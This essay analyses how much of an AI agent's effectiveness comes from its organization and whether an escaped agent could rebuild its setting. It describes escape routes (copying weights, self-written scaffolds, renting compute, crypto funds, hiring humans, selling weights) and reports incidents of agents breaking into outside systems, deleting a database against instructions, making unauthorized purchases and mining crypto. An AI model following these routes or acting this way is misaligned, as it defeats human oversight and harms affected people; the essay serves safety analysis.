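# Would an AI agent stay effective outside the organization it works in?

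## What an AI agent is made of and what it would leave behind

An AI agent is an AI model, like those behind chatbots, that works toward a goal in a loop. It takes an action, such as opening a file, running a program or sending a message, then uses the result to choose the next one. Companies use agents to write software, analyze data and answer customers. The agents do this work through things that belong to the company, such as its software, records, accounts and machines.

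How much an AI agent could do outside its organization matters mainly to people who study loss of control, in which humans can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Some think the agent gets its power from the organization and would be weak outside it. Others expect that a capable agent could soon rebuild what it needs elsewhere. Both views depend on which parts of the agent one has in mind, since those parts include people as well as files that fit on a disk.

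### The parts of an agent at work on one task

The model weights, the numbers that make up the model, are the part of an agent that most obviously fits on a disk. Training fixes them, and anyone with access can copy them as files. On their own, they only turn text into more text. The software around the model, called the scaffold (many engineers say "harness"), gives it tools, prompts, memory and the loop it runs in. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), divides the scaffold's work into six jobs: presenting the environment to the model, choosing what goes into the limited text the model works from, running the loop, carrying out actions, storing progress, and checking and restricting what the agent does.

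The scaffold is part of the agent's setting, which here means everything the agent relies on in one organization other than its weights. The setting also includes data, hardware, staff and permissions (the authorizations, accounts and credentials that let an agent use a system). The most important staff are the operators, who set the agent's tasks, supply missing facts, correct it and approve its actions.

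Suppose that some customers of a payment company pay twice when they change plans mid-month, and an engineer gives the fault to an agent. This case is invented, but Stripe's *Minions*, a two-part account of the payment company's coding agents, describes a real system that would handle it. The work begins with an operator, an engineer who usually starts the agent from the chat thread where colleagues are discussing the problem. The agent receives the whole thread and any linked pages. In the billing case, the thread might contain the complaint, two account numbers and a remark from the finance team that the trouble began in March.

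The scaffold then takes over. According to the second part of Stripe's *Minions*, Stripe adapted its scaffold from goose, a coding agent made by Block, and runs it on a development machine that already holds a recent copy of Stripe's code. The model chooses some of the steps, and ordinary code always carries out others, such as checking the style of a change. Whenever the model has to choose, the scaffold sends the text so far to the serving hardware, the computers that hold and run the weights, and receives the next action.

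The weights supply general programming skill, including the common knowledge that double charges often arise when a program repeats a request after a delay. They contain much less knowledge about Stripe, whose code runs to hundreds of millions of lines and relies on many in-house libraries that were not in the models' training data. The company makes up for this with rule files, which are written instructions that the scaffold attaches when the agent reaches a certain part of the code, and with tools for searching internal documents, tickets and code. It has nearly 500 such tools, and each agent gets a small selection.

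Company data can matter even more when the task is to find out what happened rather than to change code. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that answers employees' questions from about 70,000 datasets, many of them confusingly similar. The agent draws on records of how people have used each table, descriptions by experts, the code that produces the tables, company documents, saved corrections and live queries. In one case it could not isolate the data from an experiment until its memory held the exact string to look for.

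Once the agent at Stripe has written a repair, it must test it. Stripe has more than three million automated tests, and its agents get at most two rounds against the full test system before the work returns to the operator. The development machine can't access real customer data or the live payment services, so the repair can't affect anyone's bill until a person has reviewed it. Stripe's code handles more than $1 trillion in payments a year, and the agent can influence that money only through permissions that the staff hold.

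Other companies ask less of the operators. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI whose agents wrote all the code for a product of about a million lines. An agent can reproduce a bug, fix it and merge the change, and human review is optional. This took months of work on the agents' environment, because the agents couldn't use knowledge from chat threads or people's heads until someone had it written into the code repository. Lopopolo cautions that readers should not assume the result would carry over elsewhere without similar investment, "at least, not yet."

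### Three ways of leaving

An agent can leave its organization in three senses. Someone, or the agent itself, may copy the weights and run them on outside hardware ("copied weights" below). The agent may keep running on the company's hardware while acting on systems that belong to others ("outside action"). Or another firm may lawfully deploy the same model. The table shows what happens to each part of the agent.

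| Part | Copied weights | Outside action | Lawful deployment at another firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Scaffold | Lost, unless someone copies or replaces it | Kept | The new firm supplies one |
| Data and memory | Lost, apart from any files that leave too | Kept | Lost; the new firm has its own |
| Permissions | Mostly lost; the company can cancel the rest | Kept inside the company, absent outside it | The new firm grants its own |
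| Serving hardware | Lost | Kept until the company stops the agent | The new firm owns or rents it |
| Operators | Lost | Present, but not helping with the outside activity | New people, who have to learn the agent's habits |

An agent that left only as copied weights would lose the most, but some of what it lost would be easier to replace than the rest. A scaffold is software, and good ones are public. Bonamy and Choi's *Codex as a platform* presents the scaffold of OpenAI's coding agent Codex as open-source software that others can build into their own products. Credentials are harder to take. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that keeps many of them in a vault, away from the machine where the agent's code runs. When the agent calls an outside tool, a separate program fetches the credential and makes the call, so neither the model nor the scaffold ever handles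 it. A copy of the weights from such a service would contain no passwords to the customer's systems.

The copy would also need machines to run on, and a large model needs far more memory than an ordinary computer has. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, describes an escaped agent as accumulating computing power, labor, finance, energy and physical infrastructure, which are roughly the things its employer had been providing.

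An agent that acts outside its company loses almost no effectiveness at first, because the company still pays for the computing and maintains the scaffold. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, models in OpenAI's internal security tests gained internet access and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was still running the models, so it could stop the tests and quarantine the weights of the model chiefly responsible. An agent in this position keeps its full effectiveness only while the company can shut it down, and the company will do that only once somebody notices what the agent is doing.

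An agent could also escape notice without acting on anyone else's systems. The evaluation organization METR uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission, which could happen entirely inside one company. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR judged that agents inside four AI companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust.

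Lawful deployment elsewhere is the ordinary case and the easiest to study. Xu and colleagues built their data agent from a model and tools that OpenAI also offers to outside developers. Another firm could assemble the same agent but would lack the table descriptions and saved corrections that make it useful at OpenAI. Comparing the agent's performance at two such firms would isolate the value of company knowledge. However, it would overstate how well an escaped copy would do, because the new firm gives the agent accounts, hardware and willing colleagues, all of which an escaped copy would have to get by itself.

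The cases can also overlap. *Signals in the Noise* mentions authorized systems that begin to acquire outside resources without authorization. Such a system would be acting outside its organization while becoming more independent of it.

### Portability and recovery time

Two measures help to compare such moves. Portability is an agent's performance on a given task in a new setting, divided by its performance in the old one:

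portability = performance in the new setting ÷ performance in the old setting

Recovery time is how long the agent in the new setting takes to regain a stated share of its old performance.

A hypothetical agent repairs 40 of 50 billing faults in its original setting. In a new setting, with a public scaffold and no internal documents, it repairs 20 of the same 50, so its portability is 20/40, or 0.5. Over three weeks it builds up notes on how the billing code works, and its score rises to 36. That is 90 percent of 40, so its recovery time to 90 percent is three weeks. Another agent with the same portability might also start at 20 but reach only 22 after a year.

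In the dispute over where an agent's power comes from, people who credit the organization are mostly predicting low portability, while people who expect that the agent could rebuild its setting are predicting a short recovery time. Both predictions could be true of the same agent.

Portability also depends on how one scores performance. Xu and colleagues tested their agent on a question about daily users of an image tool. With its memory, the agent finished in 1 minute 22 seconds. Without the memory, it was still working after 22 minutes 41 seconds. If speed is the measure, portability to a setting without the memory is at most about 0.06. If a correct answer is the measure, portability could be anywhere from 0 to 1, since they do not report how the slow run ended. The agent's builders picked this single question to illustrate the value of memory, so it shows that a loss can be large but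 is weak evidence of the typical loss.

An agent can lose some parts of its setting without performing worse. Anthropic had added a feature to its scaffold because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as its context window filled up. The later Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, so the feature was useless. Portability can exceed 1 if the new scaffold is better than the old one. If the old setting blocked a task altogether, old performance was zero and portability is undefined. This is a problem because the tasks a company forbids are often the ones that matter most after an agent escapes.

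### Why no single percentage will do

No single percentage can express how much of an agent's power comes from its setting, because the contribution of each part depends on which other parts are present. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the billing agent repairs 80 percent of faults with everything in place, 60 percent without the internal documents, 50 percent without the company's own scaffold, and 20 percent without either. The documents then add 20 percentage points when the scaffold is present and 30 when it is absent, and neither figure is more correct than the other. Guo and colleagues similarly conclude from their review of the field that an agent's quality emerges from the interaction of model, scaffold, task and method of evaluation.

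Other parts can stop the work entirely if they are missing. Without permission to open the code, the agent can't repair any faults, however good its documents are. If a part's contribution is measured by removing it and seeing how much performance drops, the permission accounts for all of the agent's performance. So do the weights and the serving hardware, which means these three parts alone add up to 300 percent. Sometimes the agent can work around a missing permission. The OpenAI data agent can query only the tables that the employee asking the question may already see, but when access is missing it may turn to other datasets that the employee is allowed to use. Whether a missing permission stops the work or only makes it worse therefore depends on whether a substitute exists.

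How effective an agent would be outside its organization also depends on its goal. An agent needs Stripe's code to repair Stripe's billing system, but to write a small program for a stranger on the internet it needs only its weights, a public scaffold and a rented machine. An escaped copy would have little reason to repair its former employer's billing system, so a portability score on that task would be a poor measure of the danger it posed. Assessing that danger requires scores on tasks such as earning money or obtaining computing power, which the agent may never have practiced in its old setting.

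### Bounded and strict loss of control

If an agent loses most of its effectiveness when it leaves a company, a loss of control there may stay within that company. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, classify such events by how much damage they do and how hard they are to contain. They read 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They class eight as bounded loss of control, which causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain, perhaps at great cost. The other four are strict loss of control, which is maximally severe and permanent, and all four end in human extinction. They use "deviation" for milder events that people can easily contain, and place the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage.

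The eight and the four are counts of what people have written, and Stix and colleagues do not estimate how likely any scenario is. They also note that extinction is unusually easy to put a price on, which may have helped extinction scenarios reach the final 12.

Their scheme has separate axes for severity and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm) but uses the same damage estimate for both, so an agent that is hard to get rid of and does little harm has no clear place in it. An escaped copy with low portability could be such an agent, running from files on a distant server that nobody can find but unable to accomplish much. Whether it stayed harmless would depend on its recovery time.

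Low portability would not by itself keep a loss of control small, because an agent can do damage without leaving. In one bounded scenario, by Kalra and Boudreaux, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure. Hospitals and ports slow drastically, and the system resists removal even after people take the machines offline. Its power comes entirely from the position it already holds. Stix and colleagues add that events in one or a few countries could set off a strict loss of control that reaches every other country. They propose limiting where companies deploy agents and which resources and permissions the agents have. These limits are part of the setting, so a copy of the weights on someone else's hardware would escape many of them, though it would also lose the documents and passwords.

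## The view that the organization is the source of the agent's power

An agent that left its company as copied weights would lose the company's documents, accounts and staff. People who expect this to leave it weak can argue from four premises:

1. Results at work depend on local facts and working relationships as well as on general ability.
2. Much of this local knowledge is unwritten, so nobody can copy it as a file.
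3. Other people grant an agent its authority to act, and they can withdraw it.
4. An agent that leaves loses all of these things together, and must then compete with those who still have them.

Each writer discussed below supports one or two of the argument's premises, but none makes the whole argument. Most were writing about something else, such as economic planning or office work.

### Local facts and working relationships

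The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, explained why a central board could not plan an economy well, however expert its members. Experts can collect scientific knowledge, but not easily "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle, whose skill is going to waste, or what surplus stock could cover a gap in supplies. Hayek noted that people in any occupation still have much to learn after their theoretical training. This knowledge also goes out of date. An estate agent knows mostly about temporary opportunities, so even a perfect copy of that knowledge would soon stop being useful.

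Hayek was writing about whole economies, but his point extends naturally to an agent inside one company, because a model starts with a great deal of theoretical training but no local experience or working relationships. In the billing example, the agent heard about the finance team's remark that the trouble began in March because an engineer's colleagues were already discussing the problem. A stranger who asked the finance team the same question would probably get no answer.

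Bakal (2026), in *Knowledge Activation*, argues for this view using the example of coding agents at Yahoo. Public tests of these agents often use open-source projects, whose conventions are well represented in the models' training data. A company's deployment procedures, compliance rules and reasons for old design decisions are not well represented there, and Bakal argues that more training on public text can't supply these private facts. The agent therefore acts on general knowledge and breaks an in-house rule. When an engineer corrects it, it breaks another. Each round adds failed attempts to the limited text the model works from, which makes its later answers worse. Senior engineers also lose time correcting it.

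Yahoo's remedy was 87 skill files, which are folders of written instructions and scripts that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. In an anonymous survey, 67 engineers reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week. This suggests that the engineers found the files useful, but the survey didn't measure whether agents finish tasks more often with them. The other studies that Bakal cites conflict. Instruction files in a code repository cut agents' running time by 28 percent in one study, but in another they lowered the agents' success rate and raised costs by more than 20 percent. Bakal's explanation is that badly organized instructions do harm. If so, an agent can have plenty of local knowledge and still get little from it.

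In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) made a similar argument about office work in general. He argued that people are useful mainly because they can "build up context", learn from their failures and pick up small improvements with practice. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions were bad for the first few paragraphs and improved once he had rewritten some of its work. When the session ended, the model lost everything it had learned about his taste. He estimated that if AI progress stopped in 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

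Patel's argument only partly supports the first premise, because he credits people with both the context they have gathered and an ability to gather it. A video editor who is good at learning what one audience likes can learn what another likes. An agent with the same ability would keep it after leaving the organization, so its recovery time would be short.

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but in November he changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. His main reason is AI's rapid progress in mathematics, where people can check the answers, as they often can in AI research. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he maintained that missing learning abilities still limit today's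 models, and said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". However, he now thinks that AI systems that do AI research will soon remove this limit. If so, local context will still matter, but agents will acquire it quickly.

A more direct objection to the premise is that the need for local knowledge depends on how people arrange the work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, replying to Patel in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, argues that people would build around what models can already do rather than give up on them for failing to fit jobs designed for humans. An escaped agent could likewise choose work that needs little local knowledge. Hayek explains in his own paper that when tin becomes scarce, its users don't need to know why, or who now wants it, because the higher price is enough to make them use less. An agent with money could trade on the same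 limited information.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

The second premise depends on what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, which people can use but can't fully put into words. If local knowledge were all in documents, an agent could take it along as files. Bakal applies Polanyi's idea to software developers, much of whose effectiveness lies in practice and judgment that no document records. Bakal also cites research by Gabriel Szulanski on why good practices spread slowly even within one firm. Szulanski found that the people who had a practice often didn't know exactly why it worked, and that unwillingness to share was not the main obstacle.

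The economist Daron Acemoglu applied the point to language models in a 2023 column, which Khaleej Times published as *Would AI-enabled communism work*. Hayek had written that local knowledge cannot enter into statistics, and Acemoglu took this to imply that even an all-powerful language model could not handle it. But Hayek's reason was that statistics lump together things that differ in place and quality, which a model reading the original messages doesn't have to do. An agent could in principle read every document and message in a firm, which no employee does, and might learn things that nobody there knows.

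Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) turn this objection into an economic model in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. In the model, a headquarters and several local managers, such as café managers, decide who should own what. To produce anything, each café needs both a physical asset, the shop and its ovens, and the manager's knowledge of the neighborhood. The model reaches a form of Hayek's conclusion. If the manager can't pass that knowledge on, the business as a whole does better when the manager also owns the café, because an owner has more reason to keep learning.

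AI changes the result in two ways. It turns some of the manager's knowledge into data that headquarters can own, and it increases the amount of data that headquarters can process. Where the managers are alike, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show that central ownership is certain to do better if

λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) ÷ (N − 1))

N is the number of cafés, and K is the number that headquarters can process. α is the share of the value of a manager's effort that would remain without headquarters, and λ is how many times more valuable that effort becomes when headquarters directs the cafés together. With ten cafés and an α of 0.2, λ must be above about 6.2 if headquarters can process only two cafés, but a λ of 1.25 is enough if AI lets it process all ten.

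Firms were moving local knowledge to the center long before language models. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig recount that in the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each store when to mix dough, which varieties to emphasize and when to hand out free samples. Yahoo's 87 skill files are a recent example. Bakal's work therefore supports the premise that agents need local knowledge but weakens the premise that nobody can copy it.

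Knowledge that has moved to headquarters is still inside the company, but it is now much easier to take out. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, Goldfarb notes that a franchise's headquarters also has tacit knowledge, such as knowledge about marketing and supply chains. If AI made that knowledge transferable, the local owners could use it to run their restaurants without headquarters. An agent that left with the right files would be in a similar position, at least as far as knowledge goes.

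An agent can gain only so much from reading an organization's records. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people may keep an advantage in rare situations with little data, and in decisions that depend on a face or a tone of voice, though they expect this advantage to shrink. They estimate that models in 2025 could take in between a few hundred and a couple of thousand pages at once. Stripe's code alone is far longer, so an agent there has to search, and it has to know what to search for. OpenAI's data agent always had access to the data, but it could not isolate an experiment until the exact string was in its memory. Some facts are not in any document, so an agent would have to infer them from other records.

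The premise also fits agents less well than it fits employees. An employee's knowledge of a company builds up in their head. A model's weights don't change as it works, so whatever an agent retains about the company between sessions has to be in memory files, skill files or other records, which anyone with access can copy. If the company has trained the model further on its own data, the weights also contain some of the company's knowledge, and any copy of them will too.

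The agent can't take with it the knowledge that operators supply as the work goes on, and its notes may leave out a good deal. In 2025 Patel found that the coding agent Claude Code, which summarized long sessions to save space, often undid an improvement that the two of them had worked hard for, because the summary left out the reason for it. Even with all its notes, an escaped copy could repeat mistakes that its operators had already corrected.

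### Authority that others can withdraw

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning how far it can change the world. They expect AI to spread through the most consequential kinds of work decades after it becomes technically able to do them, because institutions and regulators slow its adoption. According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary, they expect control to stay mainly with people and organizations, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. They are arguing against the idea that superintelligent AI would make human labor superfluous, not discussing escaped agents. But if power comes from institutions, an agent that no institution recognizes would have little of it, and might know as much medicine as a physician yet be unable to get a prescription filled.

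Stix and colleagues offer a more detailed account of what an organization gives to an AI system. They divide it into deployment context, affordances and permissions:

- The deployment context is a use combined with an environment. An army might use one AI system to transcribe archived documents and another to select targets, and a malfunction in the second would be far more dangerous.
- Affordances are the resources and opportunities through which a system can affect the world, such as internet access, an email connection or the ability to run code. Access to accounts and credentials counts as an affordance.
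- Permissions are the authorizations to use those affordances. A system may be able to reach a social media site but have permission only to read it. It may also have permission to post but no access to the site, in which case the permission is useless until it gets access.

Stix and colleagues chose these factors because policymakers can act on them now. Researchers don't agree on which capabilities and tendencies would let an AI system cause a loss of control, or how strong they would have to be. A company can still ask whether a task needs a given affordance, what else that affordance would make possible, and what the smallest sufficient set of permissions is. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the work, calls the framework "a set of levers".

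The fact that a measure can prevent accidents in one place is little evidence of what an agent could do in another. Stix and colleagues hold that a system's affordances partly determine how close it comes to the limit of its capabilities, but they do not claim that an AI system would be weak outside its organization. If anything, they lean toward the opposite view, since they expect society eventually to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough capabilities, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control, or could acquire them independently.

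The premise is also weak because an agent doesn't always need authority to act. Stix and colleagues mention an AI system that deleted an entire database after people had told it not to modify the code. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, bought something when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Both systems had the technical means to do what they did, and only their instructions ruled it out. Technical barriers are stronger than instructions, but OpenAI's models got past such barriers in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. Stix and colleagues add that more advanced systems may persuade or compel people to grant them further access.

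People also have to be willing to withdraw authority. Restricting an agent makes it less useful, and Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to push companies and governments toward broader permissions. A company that had handed most of its billing to agents would find it expensive to revoke their access on suspicion alone. The premise is more convincing where an action works only if others recognize it as valid, such as signing a contract or owning a bank account. A stolen account gives an agent some of this recognition, but the owner or the bank can cancel it once they notice the theft.

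### Losing everything at once

The first three premises, if true, make it likely that the agent would lose much of its effectiveness outside the organization, but they don't show how long it would take to recover. The fourth premise, that the agent would be missing many things its rivals still have, is meant to rule out a quick recovery.

In 1986 the economist David Teece explained why inventors often profit less from their inventions than other firms do. Selling an invention takes complementary assets, such as factories, distribution and after-sales service, and the firms that own these can capture much of the profit. An escaped copy of an agent would be an extreme case, with plenty of ability but no complementary assets. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's café example, a manager who leaves a café owned by headquarters has nothing to fall back on, because she can't earn anything from knowing the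 neighborhood's tastes without equipment such as an oven. An agent owns none of its company's assets, so it would have nothing to fall back on either. Studies of people who change firms come closest to testing this in humans.

An agent that escaped its organization could face severe competition, because its rivals would include other copies of the same model. Those copies would be equally capable and would still have documents, accounts and colleagues, so the escaped agent would start at a disadvantage in any work that both could do.

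However, the fourth premise applies only to an agent whose weights are copied out of the company, not to one that acts on outside systems from the company's own hardware. Even an escaped copy doesn't have to compete for its former employer's business, because it could steal resources instead.

Complementary assets are also easier to hire than they were in 1986. Goldfarb argues that AI could give individuals capabilities that only large organizations used to have, and cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it at developing new ideas. Online platforms such as Shopify already supply small sellers with payments, logistics and analytics. Hayek observed as early as 1945 that a large factory keeps running by buying unexpected necessities, even roof tiles, from the market around it.

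Goldfarb is writing about human entrepreneurs, though, and assumes that AI remains under human control. A person can open a seller's account under their own name, while an escaped agent would need a willing human or a false identity. Goldfarb's argument also depends on capable AI spreading widely. If it spreads, the businesses an escaped agent tried to compete with, and the banks and platforms it tried to deceive, would have capable agents too.

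## The view that the agent could rebuild its setting elsewhere

An escaped agent would need a setting good enough for its own goals, not an exact copy of the one it left. People who expect a quick recovery think it could assemble this from things that are public, cheap or for sale. They can argue that the agent keeps its general ability because it takes its weights with it, and that a capable agent can write its own scaffold, since a working one is a short program. Many goals require none of the old company's data. Money can buy hardware, accounts and human help, and the weights may be worth a lot.

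### A scaffold that the agent writes itself

Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, gave models almost no scaffold to start with. The 49-line program consisted of a prompt of a few sentences, a tool for running commands, and a loop that called the model until it stopped using the tool. The tasks came from five benchmarks and included configuring software, answering questions from old US Treasury documents, and serving a simulated bank customer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed an average of 55.7 percent of them with this program and 59.6 percent with Codex. If Codex is the old setting and the 49-line program is the new one, portability is about 0.93.

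The model then improved the program over five rounds. In each round it attempted 60 tasks, read the full records and scores of its attempts, and rewrote the code it was running on. In one run the scaffold grew to 430 lines. The average score across three runs rose to 60.6 percent, about the same as Codex's. A run usually took 9 to 14 hours and cost between $203 and $650.

The rewriting also fixed a serious fault. On research questions that Xu had kept out of the five rounds, long search results overloaded the 49-line program, and the model answered 34 percent correctly. With its own scaffold, it answered 90 percent correctly.

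An escaped agent would have a harder time, because Xu supplied the machines, the connection to the model and 300 scored tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model from the same family, made its own scaffold worse, and its average score fell from 46.5 to 37.2 percent. It had shortened the record of its earlier work that it kept in view, so it lost track of what it was doing. Its runs then got longer, which it misread as useless repetition, and it shortened the record further.

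Commercial scaffolds are much longer than 430 lines. Claude Code had roughly 500,000 when Anthropic accidentally published it in March, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). However, in Xu's tests the Chinese model GLM-5.3 scored 58.9 percent with Claude Code and 59.0 percent with a scaffold of its own, and no scaffold that the models wrote was longer than 1,086 lines. Most of Claude Code's lines therefore seem to add little on tasks of this kind. An agent that wanted a large scaffold could copy one. Engineer's Codex's *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak* notes that anyone with a subscription can now have an agent rebuild a program's logic overnight from the program's tests.

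### Work that needs no company records

Freelancers earn money without access to their clients' internal systems, and an escaped agent might do the same. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The agent receives the client's brief and input files, and human judges decide whether its work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. When the index came out, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. Less than a year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 met it on 15.8 percent.

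That still leaves about five failures for every success. Claude Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, so it may have spent as much as $950 for each acceptable piece of work. An agent could improve on this by choosing projects that suit it, but agents are poor judges of such work. An automated judge that the center built from a leading model passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3 percent.

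Newer models also fall short on office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

However, the freelance failures don't come from losing an employer. The same model would probably do just as badly on the same brief inside Anthropic, so its portability on this work could be close to 1 despite its low performance. As models improve, an escaped copy would benefit as much as one that stayed.

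An agent may not need to satisfy clients. In an essay shared on the forum LessWrong as *linkpost for jan leike on self exfiltration*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike suggests that an escaped model might find an economic niche that pays its cloud computing bills, for example through crime. It could survive on far less income than it would need to compete with a large company.

### Buying hardware, accounts and human help

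Anyone with money can rent computers by the hour. In a 2024 analysis reproduced by Longterm Wiki, METR saw no decisive barrier to escaped agents multiplying on a large scale. Holding the money is a separate problem, because banks verify their customers' identities. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) points to cryptocurrency as a way for agents to exchange funds and set up businesses. It also reports that researchers affiliated with Alibaba caught an agent trying to mine cryptocurrency without permission during training.

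An agent can also buy human help. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) studies RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for jobs such as deliveries. Within two weeks of its launch in February 2026, the site reported 539,000 registered workers. The 303 jobs visible on one day had a median payment of $25 per worker and a median of 29 applications. But the site listed only 37 jobs as completed, and 35 of those had no record of a worker filling them. RentAHuman later described live deployments, including a laundromat that an AI manages, in its profile on the website of the investor Y Combinator.

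These figures suggest that an agent could easily find people willing to work for it. They are much weaker evidence that it could get work done by hiring them, and a stranger hired for $25 is a poor replacement for an engineer who knows the billing code.

The post *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* argues that an escaped AI has conflicting aims. It has to hide while improving itself and gathering resources, but large training runs and large holdings attract attention. This conflict limits an agent's growth more than its recovery. Writing a scaffold for $650 involves no training run and would look like ordinary use of a rented machine, but an agent that wanted to rival its developer would have to become much more visible.

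### The employee who leaves with the trading strategies

*Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* (Xu and Shulman, 2021) considers how an escaped AI might rival its developer. Xu and Shulman imagine a company that spends a trillion dollars to train an AI with general abilities, which then copies itself onto the internet. In a simple version of the story, the escaped AI wins because it avoids the "alignment tax", the extra resources needed to keep an AI safe and obedient. Xu and Shulman doubt this, because the developer starts with 100 to 1,000,000 times more resources.

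They compare the AI to an employee of a trillion-dollar hedge fund who goes rogue with $100 million, which is 10,000 times less than the fund has. Suppose that the employee's yearly growth factor, the number by which their capital multiplies in a year, is twice the fund's. The gap then halves every year, and it closes after

t = ln(10,000) ÷ ln(2) = 9.21 ÷ 0.693 ≈ 13.3 years

With the same advantage, a gap of 100 would take 6.6 years to close and a gap of 1,000,000 would take 19.9.

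Doubling the growth factor is a very large advantage. If the fund grows by 5 percent a year, the employee has to grow by 110 percent. A commenter, Hoagy, said that an employee who earned only 10 percent to the fund's 5 would need 189 years to catch up. The correct figure is about 198, because the gap shrinks each year by a factor of 1.10 ÷ 1.05. Hoagy added that capital can move much faster when investors hand it over, as they have done with the asset manager BlackRock.

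However, the employee may also leave with knowledge of the fund's trading strategies. The fund is valuable because it can outperform the market, so this knowledge may amount to a share of its wealth "closer to 10% than 0.01%". At 10 percent, the gap is only tenfold, and if the employee could turn the knowledge into capital, the same growth advantage would close it in 3.3 years. Xu and Shulman argue that an escaped AI is in the same position, because its weights account for much of its developer's value.

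In 2024 two traders left the firm Jane Street for the hedge fund Millennium, and Jane Street accused them of taking a strategy for trading Indian options that had earned it $1 billion in 2023. The traders credited their own experience and expertise (Claims Journal, 2024). According to BNN Bloomberg (2024), Jane Street said that its profits from the strategy had halved in March, while one of the traders said the pair had earned Millennium about $4 million by mid-April. According to Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street's India Profits Complicate Fight With Millennium* (2024), the defendants later argued that Jane Street's India options team had posted record results after the traders left. The parties settled that December without disclosing terms (Claims Journal, 2024).

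Both sides chose their figures to win a lawsuit, so the case can't show how much of the strategy's value moved with the traders. If the defendants were right, very little had moved by mid-April, even though the traders had joined a firm with plenty of capital and staff. An escaped agent would start with neither, but it would have an exact copy of its weights, whereas a trader takes only what they remember.

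### What the weights would be worth to a rival

Xu and Shulman estimate that a rival would value the trillion-dollar AI's weights at $50 billion to $1.5 trillion. They assume that a monopoly on the AI is worth one to three times what it cost to train, that a second seller halves the total profit, and that the rival wins 10 to 50 percent of the market.

| Step | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a monopoly | $1 trillion | $3 trillion |
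| Total profit after competition halves it | $0.5 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Rival's share of the market | 10 percent | 50 percent |
| Value of the weights to the rival | $50 billion | $750 billion |

Applied consistently, their assumptions give a range of $50 billion to $750 billion. The low end matches their figure, but the high end is half of theirs. They seem to have taken 50 percent of $3 trillion, which is $1.5 trillion, without then halving it.

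Competition may also cut the profit by more than half. Another commenter, Ben Pace, noted that two sellers can undercut each other until the price is close to the cost of production. If competition cut the profit by 90 percent instead of 50, the range would be $10 billion to $150 billion. Mark Xu, who wrote the post from interviews with Carl Shulman, replied that he was unsure what would happen and had briefly searched for data but found none.

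An argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano links the value of an AI's weights to the cost of training it. If someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier an investor could have profited by spending half as much on a weaker AI that would transform the world without being able to take it over. Investors who foresee this bid up chip prices and researchers' pay until training returns perhaps 3 times its cost, but not 30. If investors don't foresee it, the weights could be worth far more than they cost to train.

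The trillion-dollar figure is an assumption, so the proportions are more useful than the totals. The corrected range is 5 to 75 percent of the training cost. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, that would be $50 million to $750 million, and even the low end would rent many machines. These amounts are the most a rival should be willing to pay, and the agent would have to bargain for its share.

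### Whether anyone would buy

A buyer would be handling stolen property. Jane Street sued within months of losing two traders, and a developer that lost its most valuable model would presumably do more. Xu and Shulman acknowledge that legal action, customer loyalty and distrust of the AI would reduce the buyer's sales, but they answer that the buyer might operate in another jurisdiction, perhaps one that export controls had cut off from the technology.

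There are signs of demand for model weights from such places. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes American concern that foreign competitors are training cheaper models on the outputs of leading ones. A company that goes to this trouble might well want the weights too, but distillation already gives it much of what it wants, which limits what it would pay for them.

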